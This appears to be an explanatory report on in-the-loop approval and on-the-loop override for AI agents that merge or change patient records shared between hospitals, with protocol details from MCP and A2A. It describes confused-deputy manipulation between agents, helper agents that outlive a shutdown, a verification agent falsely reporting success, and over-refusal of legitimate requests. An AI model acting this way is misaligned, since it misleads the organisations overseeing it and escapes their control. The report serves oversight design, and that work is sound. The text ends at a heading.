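# Human approval and human override of AI agents that act on records shared between organisations

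## What are federated records, and what can an AI agent do to them?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task for an organisation by choosing its own steps. Some of these tasks involve records about people, such as patient files or entries in a population register, and several organisations often hold records about the same person. When one organisation's agent links or changes such a record, the others may act on the result. The two main ways to oversee these agents are to have a person approve each action before it takes effect, or to have a person watch the agent work, with the power to override it. How well either method works depends on what the agent can do to the records and who else relies on them.

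### What makes a system an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government's industry department, defines an agent as a system that works in a loop. A large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, plans how to make progress on a task. It then acts through the tools it has, such as a database query or a web form, observes the outcome and plans again. By this definition, a matching program that compares the names and dates of birth in two records, returns a score and stops is not an agent, though an agent can use it as a tool.

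The harness is ordinary software around the model that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. It is one place where a developer can add an approval checkpoint, which makes a proposed action wait for a person's decision.

Agents do best where a program can check their output immediately, which is why they have advanced most in writing code. Reid and colleagues name law as a field where agents struggle, because checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. Much work on records seems more like legal work than coding. For example, no automatic test can settle whether two patient files describe one man or a father and son who share a name and an address.

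### Three ways to share records without pooling them

Federated records are records about the same people or things that several organisations use together under common rules, with each organisation keeping control of its own. The record holder is the organisation that controls a given record and is answerable for its accuracy and disclosure. "Federated" describes who controls the records, whatever technology they use. Three arrangements are common, and a mistake spreads differently in each.

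In the simplest arrangement, the records stay where they are and other organisations send queries to them. Estonia's government data exchange, X-tee, works this way. In *Introduction of X-tee*, a guide on the operator's site, Veldre (2016) traces the design to 1996, when Estonian television reported on an illegal database that combined home addresses, debts and other private data. The state has tried to avoid central databases ever since.

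Veldre gives the example of a municipality that finds a stray pet with a microchip. It sends one request to the pet register to identify the owner and another to the population register to find that person. Even after joining the exchange, the municipality needs a separate agreement with each register, and it must also prove to the population register that a public task requires the data. Requests follow prepared templates, so nobody can send an open-ended question. An agent on such a system would have the same limits unless its developers gave it another way to access the records.

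X-tee runs on software called X-Road. According to X-Road's technology overview, data pass directly between the two parties, each party stores its own evidence of the exchange, and each provider decides which systems may use its services. *X-Road Insights*, by the software company Nortal, reports about 21 million requests a day among 1,083 organisations between December 2025 and May 2026, based on the public logs.

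European data spaces follow the same principle, but the parties can negotiate access for each request. *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (Grunewald, Gentzen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each participant hosts its own data behind software called a connector. The provider's connector publishes a catalogue with machine-readable terms of use. The transfer begins only after the consumer's connector has negotiated a contract on those terms.

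A shared index adds a common list of who is who, which belongs to no single record holder. CommonWell Health Alliance, a nonprofit health data network in the United States, runs one called the Master Person Index. It matches patients across care settings by automated and manual means, and a second service uses the matches to find every place where a patient has received care. CommonWell Health Alliance (2024) calls that second service a "virtual table of contents" for the patient's records. According to a November 2025 release on Business Wire, the network reaches 261 million patients and more than 125,000 provider organisations.

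The clinical files stay with the hospitals. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes two stages in how such record locators work. The index first returns only a pointer to the institutions that hold records, and the requester must then meet each institution's own conditions for disclosure. The second stage protects against a requester who has no right to a file. It protects much less against a wrong match, because the requester has a legitimate reason to ask but receives a stranger's file.

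In the remaining arrangement, each organisation keeps its own copy of the record, and messages carry changes between the copies. NC HealthConnex, North Carolina's state health information exchange, is fairly close to this arrangement. It has two-way connections with the record systems that hospitals and practices use, and it belongs to a national network of 45 exchanges that send each other alerts. However, its operator says only that information flows, and does not promise that the copies agree.

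Veldre points out that when one database receives an update and another does not, duplicate records end up with different contents, and nobody can say which is accurate. His hypothetical example is a person who has exceeded a yearly credit limit in one region but not in another. An agent that corrects one copy can cause this mismatch, even when the correction is right.

Real networks mix these arrangements. For example, a hospital might find a document through an index and save a local copy, which the index does not control.

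### The three-hospital example, its parties and the possible actions

Hospitals A, B and C share a patient index like CommonWell's. A has deployed an agent to clean up its patient registrations. The agent compares a record that A holds with one that B holds, finds the same surname and date of birth and two similar addresses, and concludes that both records belong to one patient and should be merged. In this example, merging means listing both records under one person in the index. Each hospital's own file stays where it is. C has not yet treated anyone under either record, but it will look the patient up in the index when they have an appointment there.

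The case is invented, but the agent's task is real. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, health care facilities fail to link records for the same patient as often as half the time. A missed link is also harmful, because C's doctor then sees only part of a medical history and assumes it is complete.

Four parties have a stake in the merge:

- The deploying organisation runs the agent and gives it its task and permissions. Here that is A.
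- The record holders are A for one record and B for the other. B did not choose the agent and may not know that it exists.
- The other users of the record act on what the index shows them. C is one.
- The person described is one patient if the agent is right and two if it is wrong. In the second case neither of them is likely to learn of the merge before it causes trouble.

There is also an operator that runs the index and enforces its rules, as CommonWell does for its network.

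An agent could do more than merge records. The table lists six actions, how each might look at hospital A, and a way staff or conventional software can already do it. Several of these ways come from the National Record Locator, an index of pointers to patient information in the British health service, described in NHS Digital's *National Record Locator FHIR API*.

| Action | What A's agent might do | Existing route |
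|---|---|---|
| Read | Retrieve B's record to compare it with A's | A query over X-tee, under an agreement with the register |
| Disclose | Send A's record to C | A link in CommonWell's index, which opens a patient's record to other practices |
| Correct | Change a wrong date of birth | An update to a register over X-tee; a pointer marked "entered in error" (NHS Digital) |
| Link or merge | Place A's and B's records under one person | A link that a user adds in CommonWell's index |
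| Delete | Remove a duplicate | Deletion of a pointer by the organisation that created it (NHS Digital) |
| Trigger a decision about a person | Cancel an appointment as a duplicate | The query that a police officer makes over X-tee when issuing a speeding ticket (Veldre) |

The categories overlap. When A reads a record held by B, B is also disclosing it to A. Deleting a pointer leaves the underlying record in place but hides it from anyone who searches the index, so the effect on C may be much the same as if the record itself had been deleted.

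Merging is the clearest case of one action that includes another. CommonWell Health Alliance's *CommonWell Concepts* (2017) explains that when a user links a local patient's record to records elsewhere, the remote practices can retrieve data from the linking practice in return. An agent with permission to link records therefore also has, in practice, permission to disclose them. An organisation could easily miss this if it sorted its agent's permissions by action name.

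Links between records can also vary in strength. Under CommonWell Health Alliance's *CommonWell Use Case Specification* (2022), a user can add, upgrade or downgrade a link between a local patient and the shared person record, and can take a patient out of probabilistic matching. A's agent might therefore be able to propose something weaker than a full merge.

### Who can reach what

Hospital A can switch off its own agent, but it cannot inspect Hospital B's systems or tell Hospital C what to do with a file that C has already opened. Reid and colleagues base their whole framework on this difference in control. They sort deployments into tiers according to the pair of agents with the least governance in common.

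Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system, as when an insurer runs its own claims-processing pipeline. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment on agreed terms. Each governs its own agents and cannot act unilaterally on the others'. In open environments, agents deal with unknown counterparties on public infrastructure with no central authority, and distrust is the sensible default.

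Federated records fall almost by definition under federated governance. X-Road's operator decides who may join, and certificates establish each member's identity, so members know who they are dealing with. But no one has authority over all of them. Instead, the members share an agreement, which covers matters such as obligations, liability and disputes, and a common infrastructure of message formats, identity checks and monitoring. If A wants a safeguard that also binds B and C, A has to get it into the agreement or the infrastructure.

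Reid and colleagues identify several risks at this tier that directly affect records. Each organisation keeps its own logs, which are not combined by default, so after a bad merge A may see what its agent submitted but not what C did next. A field labelled "authorised" may also mean one thing to the sender and another to the receiver, and nothing flags the error because each side acts correctly on its own reading. Once an organisation has sent data to another, it cannot reverse the transfer alone.

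The framework does not fit the hospital example exactly, because Reid and colleagues analyse interactions between two or more agents, while B and C may have only staff and conventional software. The argument about reach still applies, because it depends on who controls which system and would hold even if every counterparty were a clerk. Reid and colleagues also count any unit with its own governing authority, even a team, as an organisation, so two divisions of one hospital group can stand in the same relation as A and B.

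### What agents do on shared records today

Most AI agents in use do fairly little. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and report two dominant patterns: internal agents whose output a person or a program can review, and tightly scoped customer-facing agents that, for instance, turn submitted documents into structured data. Organisations rarely set up systems that connect several agents. Some agents do make decisions about people. Reid and colleagues list Allianz's Nemo, which assesses and resolves simple insurance claims within set procedures, a much more limited role than rewriting records that other organisations depend on.

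Automatic linking, however, is routine. CommonWell's index uses an algorithm to score and match patients across its network. Such an algorithm applies a fixed procedure to the fields it receives. An agent could also look for further evidence, query another hospital and decide that two records that nearly match belong to the same patient. This makes the agent more useful on hard cases, but it also makes its errors harder to predict.

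The most detailed test of an agent on federated data used a prototype that Grunewald and colleagues built at the Technical University of Braunschweig. A user types a request in ordinary language. The agent fetches the catalogues of three simulated providers, which together offer 30 datasets, and compares their terms on location, price, permitted purpose and type of user. It picks a provider, has the connector negotiate a contract and downloads the data. Other agents can then train a model on the data or draw charts, and a verification agent checks the result.

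Across 600 runs, the system completed 88.7% of its tasks. Requests phrased technically succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 72% for those phrased casually. Nearly all routing errors were refusals of legitimate requests, and no data leaked in the 120 runs where no provider could properly serve the user. The 72% figure may understate how well the agent handles casual requests, because scripted replies stood in for a human user and the agent gave up when a reply contained too little information.

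A second set of 600 runs varied only the user's location. The request should have been refused in 330 of them, and the user received no data in any of the 330, although the verification agent reported success in three. No data was released because the providers' own software checked the user's signed credentials and refused the requests. This safeguard belonged to the record holders and did not depend on any language model's judgement. Grunewald and colleagues add that their verification agent runs on the same model as the agents it checks, so it may make the same mistakes.

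These results are only suggestive for records about people, because the data were public images of handwritten digits and the team assumed honest users and honest providers. The paper's introduction also describes the system as combining "federated data fragments", but none of the five test cases measured this, since each called for data from a single provider or for a refusal. The team therefore did not test whether an agent can tell that fragments from different holders belong together, which is the question A's agent faces.

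Other work is at an even earlier stage. Grunewald and colleagues describe another group's prototype that lets a language model query a data space of connected devices through read-only tools. *Beyond Federated Learning* (Li, Funk and Saeed, 2026) proposes a network, not yet built, of hospital agents that would exchange abstracted traces of clinical reasoning while the raw records stay local. The two working prototypes retrieve data, and neither corrects, merges or deletes a record that another organisation holds.

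## What separates approval before an action from override after it?

Suppose hospital A's agent concludes that a record at hospital A and a record at hospital B belong to the same patient. Hospital A could require someone in its records office to approve the merge first, or it could let the merge go through while that person watches and steps in if it looks wrong. The person can reject the merge in both cases, but if they do nothing, the records stay separate in the first case and are merged in the second.

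### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026) define this difference in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot effectively produce an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override it. The default is what happens when nobody outside the process steps in. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

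In-the-loop mode requires a person, the approver, to approve an agent's action on a record before it can take effect. In on-the-loop mode, the action takes effect by default, but a person, the supervisor, can prevent, change or reverse it.

A single incident may not reveal whether an organisation requires approval before an action or relies on override after it. If a supervisor vetoes a merge, the outcome depends on her as much as it would on an approver who refused it, and Baum and Laux accept that the two roles coincide for that one decision. The roles differ for merges that nobody stopped, because an approver had to allow each one, while a supervisor may never have seen them.

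An approver who falls behind therefore leaves true matches unlinked, so C's doctor sees only part of a patient's medical history. If a supervisor falls behind, false matches stay in the index, and C's doctor may read the wrong patient's file.

### Where the terms come from

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) ranks systems on a ten-level scale by how much authority the machine has. It applies the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Under this model, A's agent could search for duplicates with no human involvement and still need permission to merge them.

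At level 5 of the scale, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The scale treats this as one more step towards machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind, because the action no longer waits for approval and goes ahead unless the person stops it.

Approval and override lead to different results when the reviewer doesn't respond. Suppose the agent proposes 50 merges a day while A's only records officer is away for seven days. At level 5, where each merge needs her approval, she returns to 350 proposals and an unchanged index. At level 6, where merges take effect unless she vetoes them within 24 hours, about 300 have already taken effect. A longer window would reduce that number, but any merge she hadn't vetoed would still take effect when its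 window closed.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" have long been used in the debate about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, sorted robotic weapons into three groups. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon can do both by itself, but an operator can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input.

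Two defence systems in that report show that the time available has little to do with whether a human control counts as approval or override. Israel's Iron Dome sends its operator a recommendation within a split second of detecting a rocket, and the operator must immediately decide whether to give the command to fire. The American C-RAM also shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to the robotic warfare expert Peter W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, its operator can only veto the shot and has half a second to do so. If the operator does nothing, Iron Dome does not fire, but C-RAM, on Singer's account, does. A US Army publication instead describes a human operator who certifies C-RAM's target. If C-RAM cannot fire without that certification, it requires approval, as Iron Dome does.

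Human Rights Watch counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, focused more on the quality of control. They asked whether operators make informed, conscious decisions, whether they have enough information to judge that an action is lawful, and whether designers have tested the weapon and operators have had proper training. A system in either mode can fail these conditions, so it is clearer to settle first which mode it is in and then ask how well the person does the job.

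The term "human-in-the-loop" has never had a settled meaning. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons used "semi-autonomous" for what *Losing Humanity* had called human-in-the-loop. Smith (2016), in a law journal, complained that casual talk of humans "in the loop" obscures the system it is supposed to describe. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the term for systems in which AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively, which is close to what Baum and Laux call on-the-loop. A hospital that buys an agent with a "human in the loop" should therefore ask the vendor what happens when the human does not respond.

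### Three forms of on-the-loop control

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop control by when the supervisor can intervene. In the synchronous form, the supervisor can intervene before a particular output takes effect. At hospital A, she might watch proposed merges arrive on a dashboard and stop one that would combine a father's record with his son's.

In the asynchronous form, she reviews the agent's work periodically and changes how it behaves in future. She might read a month of merge logs, notice that the agent confuses twins, and have its instructions rewritten. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied a similar job at a university. Eight tutors read anonymised logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and each gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. Their feedback came too late to change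 the answers students had received, and the team used it to update the model only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

The anticipatory form consists of limits that a person sets before the agent acts, such as a rule that it may never merge the records of children. Baum and Laux count such limits as on-the-loop control only if they concern a live process in a particular setting and the person can revise them after seeing how the agent behaves. A limit that nobody can revise is part of the design. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "over the loop", for more distant control, in which a person sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. This combines the anticipatory form with the asynchronous one.

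Only synchronous control lets a person decide whether an individual merge happens. The other two forms of control affect the process as a whole.

This leaves a gap for records. Suppose the officer discovers on Monday that a merge from Friday was wrong, and she separates the two patients again. She was too late for synchronous control, because the merge had taken effect and C may have used it. But she has done more than adjust the agent's future behaviour, which is how Baum and Laux describe asynchronous control. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that Baum co-wrote, explicitly includes reversing faulty decisions among the ways a person can influence a system. It makes sense to count reversal as on-the-loop control too, as long as it is distinguished from a veto, which would have kept the wrong merge out of the index.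 A reversal is a second change to a record that others may already have relied on.

### Classifying the hard cases

Many real arrangements have features of both modes. The table applies the same test to seven of them, showing what happens to a merge if A's records officer does nothing.

| Arrangement at hospital A | If the officer does nothing | Mode for each merge |
|---|---|---|
| Hold period: a merge takes effect after 24 hours unless she vetoes it | The merge takes effect | On the loop, synchronous |
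| A batch that goes out when she releases it | The batch waits | In the loop |
| A batch that goes out every Friday, minus any merges she has removed | The batch goes out | On the loop, synchronous |
| Approval of a list of named pairs | No pair on the list merges | In the loop |
| Approval of a general plan, which the agent then applies to pairs it finds | Once she has approved the plan, the merges take effect | On the loop, if she can still intervene |
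| A mandatory sign-off that she gives without reading | The merge waits | In the loop |
| Limits set in advance, with nobody watching | Every merge within the limits takes effect | On the loop, anticipatory |

A hold period gives a person a fixed time to veto a decided action, which otherwise takes effect without consent. This is the same as level 6. It provides synchronous control only if the merge has no effect during that time. If the index already shows C a "probable match" before the period ends, C's doctor may act on it, and a veto the next morning would be too late for that patient.

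Baum and Laux's classification of batch review seems wrong, or at least incomplete. They place decisions "released only after batch review" on the loop, as synchronous control with a delay. Yet they also hold that if an output needs a person's endorsement to take effect, that person is in the loop, however routine the endorsement. A batch that cannot leave without the reviewer's release meets this definition of a gate, so the reviewer is better classed as in the loop. The on-the-loop label fits the Friday timer, where the batch leaves whether or not anyone has looked at it.

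A reviewer who releases a batch of 400 merges after opening only 20 has assessed only those 20, but she has still approved all 400 in advance, because none could take effect until she released the batch.

Whether an officer who approves a plan is in the loop is best judged for each merge. The agent would merge nothing without her go-ahead, but if that were enough, every system would be in the loop, since somebody had to turn it on. If the plan names 40 pairs of records and the software prevents the agent from touching any others, her approval covers each pair. If the plan reads "merge records that share a surname, a date of birth and a similar address", the agent decides which pairs qualify, and each merge goes ahead unless someone intervenes. She is then on the loop if she can halt the run or undo a merge, and otherwise she has no control over the individual merge. The wording of a plan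 can hide this difference. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite interviews in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

An officer who approves merges without reading the requests is still a gate, because the merges stop if she falls ill. Human Rights Watch's approach to weapons would suggest reclassifying her because her involvement is nominal, but that would hide the fault, which is that she is not doing the work. The hospital has the right structure, and a different one would not necessarily make her do it. The classification changes only when she no longer contributes to the merges at all, for example if she writes a script that clicks "approve" on every request. The script is then an automatic reviewer, meaning a model or rule that allows or blocks an agent's action in place of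 a person.

A gate can also fail because the request comes too late. If the approval prompt appears after the agent has sent A's file to C, the officer's answer cannot prevent the transfer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes a request that follows an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

Limits set in advance are the weakest case on the list. They can rule out whole categories of error, but they don't let anyone stop a wrong merge that falls within them. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency too fast for any human to intervene, although someone can adjust the braking thresholds beforehand.

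### One agent, two modes

A mode applies to a type of action, so one agent can work under several modes. The same car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes, which puts the driver in the loop for that decision. It picks routes by default, and the driver can override them.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a common mixture of approval and override. In one of its four levels of human involvement, the agent works by itself most of the time and asks for a person's approval only when something has failed or the stakes are high, such as before it deletes a database or makes a payment above a fixed limit. Hospital A could likewise let its agent read B's record and correct misspelt street names under supervision, but require approval for each merge.

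Requiring approval for some actions but not others works only if the actions that don't need approval can't produce the same effect as those that do. In CommonWell's network, a link also discloses data. An agent that needed approval to disclose a file but could create links by default could therefore open the file to other practices without approval.

The mode also depends on whose position one describes. A merge may need approval from A's officer but not from B's staff, who are on the loop only if B has its own means of stopping or reversing it.

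### Is a required approver an overseer?

Much current guidance counts required approvals as a form of human oversight. IMDA's advice on "meaningful human oversight" begins with checkpoints where an agent needs a person's approval, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints alongside on-the-loop monitoring. Software architects use the term the same way. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), human oversight consists of checkpoints that pause an action, show a reviewer the context and resume according to the reviewer's decision.

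Baum and Laux reject this usage. They take oversight to mean that someone monitors a running process from outside it and intervenes when necessary. A required approver is part of what makes the process run, so in that role she cannot be outside it. They define a human overseer as a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce AI-induced risks. They conclude that every overseer has an on-the-loop role, and they use this to distinguish the requirements of Article 22 of the GDPR from those of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

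An approver who does her job well opens both files, sees that the blood groups differ, telephones B and refuses the merge. She has caught the agent's error before it could hurt anyone, which is what most people want from oversight. It seems odd to say that she has not overseen the agent because the merge needed her consent. If the hospital replaced the approval step with a 24-hour hold, and she made the same checks and vetoed the same merge, Baum and Laux would readily call it oversight.

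Their definition of an overseer does not require this conclusion either. A trained approver with time and access to both files can monitor what the agent proposes and intervene to reduce risk. The further premise that oversight is external by definition excludes her, but that premise is a choice about how to use the word. Sterz and colleagues, including Baum, chose differently two years earlier, defining oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence it. A good approver can meet all four of their conditions for effective oversight: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions.

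Both approval and override fail as safeguards when the person responsible doesn't pay attention. A careless approver who clicks "approve" 50 times a day seems to support Baum and Laux's position, and Faas and colleagues, applying the taxonomy, say that a gate someone passes routinely supplies no oversight. But few defenders of approval checkpoints would disagree, and IMDA also tells organisations to train approvers, keep requests short and clear, and audit whether the oversight still works. A supervisor who never looks at her dashboard provides no oversight either, though she has the position that Baum and Laux require.

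Baum and Laux's claim is most convincing about the things an approver cannot see. A's approver sees the merges that the agent proposes but not the true matches it failed to propose, and she is badly placed to notice that over six months she has gradually stopped refusing any. Someone outside the process can look for both problems, and Baum and Laux explicitly say that an overseer may need to correct the approver too. This is a good reason to keep the two jobs apart, even for someone who calls both of them oversight, because an organisation with many approval steps may still have nobody who checks whether the approvals are any good.

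### When one person holds both roles

In a small records office, the approver may be the only person who understands the agent well enough to supervise it. Agents make this arrangement more likely. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents prompt their users for approval during operation, which blurs the line between user and overseer and leaves one person to do her own task while judging the safety of every step.

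Baum and Laux do not think the double role refutes their theory, because one person can hold both roles, just as a driver can set the destination and also stand ready to take over from the car. The roles stay distinct because they involve different tasks. As approver, A's officer decides whether this merge may proceed. As supervisor, she asks whether the agent, and her own handling of its requests, are working properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Baum and Laux co-wrote, also allows one person to fill several roles, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also overrides its mistakes.

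This answer keeps the definitions consistent, but it also narrows the dispute with IMDA. If a diligent approver is usually an overseer as well, then approval often does involve oversight, and the two sides disagree mainly about which of her activities should be called oversight.

Baum and Laux concede that the combination is risky in practice. Someone who helps run a process has an interest in it running smoothly and may lose the distance needed to criticise it. She may also accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Baum and Laux propose two remedies but expect neither to remove the tension.

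One option is to add a reviewer elsewhere in the organisation. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. At hospital A, the records officer could keep the real-time role while someone who does not report to her examines a monthly sample of her approvals. However, when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them, and concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions.

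The other remedy is to show the officer evidence that does not come from the agent, particularly when it conflicts with what she is about to approve. A conventional matching program could score the same pair of records, and the screen could flag any disagreement before she decides. This helps only if the second score is reasonably independent. If the agent used that program to find the pair, the two will tend to agree, and the officer will count the same evidence twice.

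## How does each mode work, step by step, across several organisations?

In both modes, when hospital A's agent proposes to merge one of A's records with one of B's, software first checks the proposal against rules that A and the network have set, such as a ban on merging children's records. These checks should run outside the agent, because a model that misinterprets its task may also misinterpret its limits. *Agent-Native Applications* proposes putting a separate software layer between the agent and its tools to enforce the limits and produce an audit record.

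### A merge that waits for approval

If the proposal passes the rules, in-the-loop mode continues as follows:

1. The system saves the task and pauses it. It keeps the exact change proposed, the evidence for it and the version of each record that the agent compared, because the answer may come days later.
2. It finds an approver who has authority over this kind of merge and is at work.
3. It shows her the evidence, including anything that counts against a match, such as different first names. It also shows what the merge would do, including any access to A's data that the new link would give other practices.
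4. She approves or refuses. The system ties her consent to this pair of records, so that it cannot authorise a merge of some other pair.
5. Just before the merge, the system checks that she and the agent still have the authority they had, and that neither record has changed.
6. The index makes the merge, once, and records who approved it.

If the system skips the fifth step, an approval from Monday can authorise a merge on Wednesday that nobody would approve by then.

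### A merge that runs first

In on-the-loop mode, the person comes in after the action:

1. The index makes the merge as soon as the proposal passes the rules, or at the end of a hold period if the network uses one.
2. It logs the evidence and the state of both entries before the merge. From then on, it also logs every organisation that looks up the merged entry.
3. It alerts the supervisor.
4. She judges whether the match is right, for which she needs the same evidence as an approver.
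5. If the match is wrong, she stops the agent, has the index separate the two patients, and sends a notice to every organisation that used the merged entry.

Suppose the merge takes effect at 9:00, C's clinic looks the patient up at 9:40, and the supervisor spots the error at 11:00. Separating the entries corrects the index but not the page C downloaded. C may then need a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets one that can't simply be rolled back. If the index did not log C's lookup, nobody will know to warn C.

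Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which someone shuts down an agent but the helper agents it launched keep running. They recommend passing the shutdown signal to every helper and giving each one a time limit in case it loses contact with the agent that launched it. Separating the records also requires marking them in the index as belonging to different people. Otherwise the agent may find the same surname and date of birth the next night and merge them again.

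A's supervisor also depends on the operator and C to complete the override. For data leaks, Reid and colleagues advise organisations to agree on a joint response before any incident. A wrong merge calls for the same preparation, including a named contact at each hospital and a deadline for each hospital to confirm that it has acted on the notice.

### Whose approval counts?

A's officer can consent for A, but the merge also changes what other hospitals see next to B's record, which B is responsible for. The network could accept A's approval alone, require approval from both hospitals, or leave the decision to the operator's staff. It has to settle this in its agreement, because a message format that carries an approval can't establish who had the right to give it.

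Requiring both approvals gives two people a chance to catch a false match, but it leaves a true match unlinked whenever either office falls behind. A compromise is to require A's approval and give B a few days to object, which puts A in the loop and B on the loop for the same merge.

Suppose the network requires both approvals and B has its own agent to answer requests. A's agent sends a well-formed request, and B's agent treats it as a legitimate instruction and agrees. Reid and colleagues call this a confused deputy, where an agent that lacks a permission gets another agent that has it to act on its behalf. Language models are especially prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority of whoever instructs them. To prevent this, no system should treat a request as proof of its own authorisation. B's consent should therefore come from B's own approval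 system, and the index should ignore a field in A's message that reads "B approved".

### Reaching the approver and showing her enough

A's agent should not need to know who works in B's records office. It can address the request to B as an organisation and let B's system pass it to whoever is on duty. This keeps working when B's staff change, and it stops A from choosing the most lenient approver.

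Deciding what the two officers may see is harder. Each could judge the match better by reading the other hospital's file, but reading it is a disclosure. If the records describe different people, the officers will have read an unrelated patient's medical history. Even the request reveals to B that a person with this name is a patient at A, which is sensitive if A is a psychiatric hospital.

One approach is to show only the fields that the agent compared and to release more if those aren't enough. Reid and colleagues describe another technique, for agents that negotiate with each other, in which one side certifies a claim without revealing the underlying details. A buyer might prove that it has sufficient funds without showing its balance. B could similarly confirm whether its patient's blood group matches the one on A's file. This protects the rest of the file, but it helps only with questions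 that somebody thought to ask. An officer who reads both files might notice something nobody asked about, such as that one patient was in surgery at B on the day the other attended a clinic at A.

### What silence means

If B never answers, the network needs a rule for what happens next.

| Meaning of silence | What happens to the merge | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expire | The request lapses with no decision, and the agent may ask again | A true match stays unlinked, and B's officer may receive the same request every week |
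| Refuse | The system records that B said no | A staff holiday becomes evidence that the records belong to different people |
| Proceed | The merge takes effect at the deadline | A false match reaches C although nobody at B looked at it |

The agent needs to distinguish refusal from expiry when it finds the same pair again. After a refusal, it should leave the pair alone unless new evidence appears, but after an expiry it has no reason to think that anyone objected. A developer could easily treat the two as the same because both leave the index unchanged.

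If silence means "proceed", B is on the loop, even if the form calls this B's approval. The deadline should start only when B's system confirms that it received the request. If it starts when A sends the request and the connection is broken, B will be treated as consenting to a request it never received.

### Tool confirmation in the Model Context Protocol

Developers can build parts of both sequences from published standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools such as databases. In the hospital example, A would run the client, which makes requests, and the index operator would run the server, which carries them out.

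Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that the client show the user a call's inputs before sending it. Because these are only recommendations, and developers choose the form of the interaction, an ordinary call from A doesn't prove to the operator that anyone at A saw it. The specification does require clients to distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless the description comes from a trusted server, so A should not waive approval just because an unfamiliar tool is labelled harmless.

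The July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the server a standard way to stop partway through a call and ask for confirmation without holding a connection open. The server replies that it needs input, and the client collects an answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, gives the example of confirming a query that would delete data. In the hospital case, the operator could use this to build a check into the merge that A's software cannot skip.

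Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* explains how the server can recognise the call when the client sends it again. The server puts what it needs to remember in a string, which the client must send back unchanged. To prevent misuse, the string should include the caller's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request (a short code computed from its main details). If the string affects authorisation, the server must also protect it against tampering. An approval to merge A's record 17 with B's record 52 then can't be used to merge record 17 with record 53.

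This mechanism sends the question back to A's client, which made the call, so the question does not reach B's officer. If the server follows the advice to tie the string to the caller, B's officer also can't resume A's call under her own login. The operator has to obtain B's consent separately. An answer also doesn't prove that a person gave it, since the client may gather the information "from the user or other sources".

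The returning call may also run more than once. TinyFish's newsletter article *the protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that resuming a call is a retry, and quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Suppose a network fault causes A's client to send an approved merge twice, and the second copy arrives just after a supervisor has separated the patients' records. The second copy would still carry a valid approval, so the index could merge the records again. The expiry time limits this danger but does not remove it, so the index itself must ensure that each approval works only once.

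A short expiry suits a user who is at the screen, but a records officer may need two days. For longer waits, an official extension lets the server return a task that the client checks periodically. The client uses one kind of request to check the task and another to send input to it, according to the change notes from Model Context Protocol (2026). A server may not assume that an answer will come, and the protocol still leaves the developer to decide what to do if it doesn't.

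### Paused tasks in the Agent2Agent protocol

*Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out an open standard that lets independent agents communicate without having to reveal how they work inside. This suits a request for B's consent better than a tool call does, because A's agent can send B's agent a task, such as "confirm whether these two records match", and B's system can pass it to the right person without showing A its staff list.

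According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, a task in version 1.0 of the protocol is in one of nine states, and the state determines what the client has to do. One state means the task is waiting for more input, and another means it is waiting for authorisation. A's agent can therefore tell a pause from a failure and keep the merge on hold.

The state does not identify the person at B who has to act, or show whether she has seen the request. If the task later changes to "completed", A can't tell from that alone whether an officer compared the files or B's agent answered by itself. The hospitals would need to agree on what evidence of approval B must return, such as a statement signed by its approval system.

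### Delayed consent through OpenID

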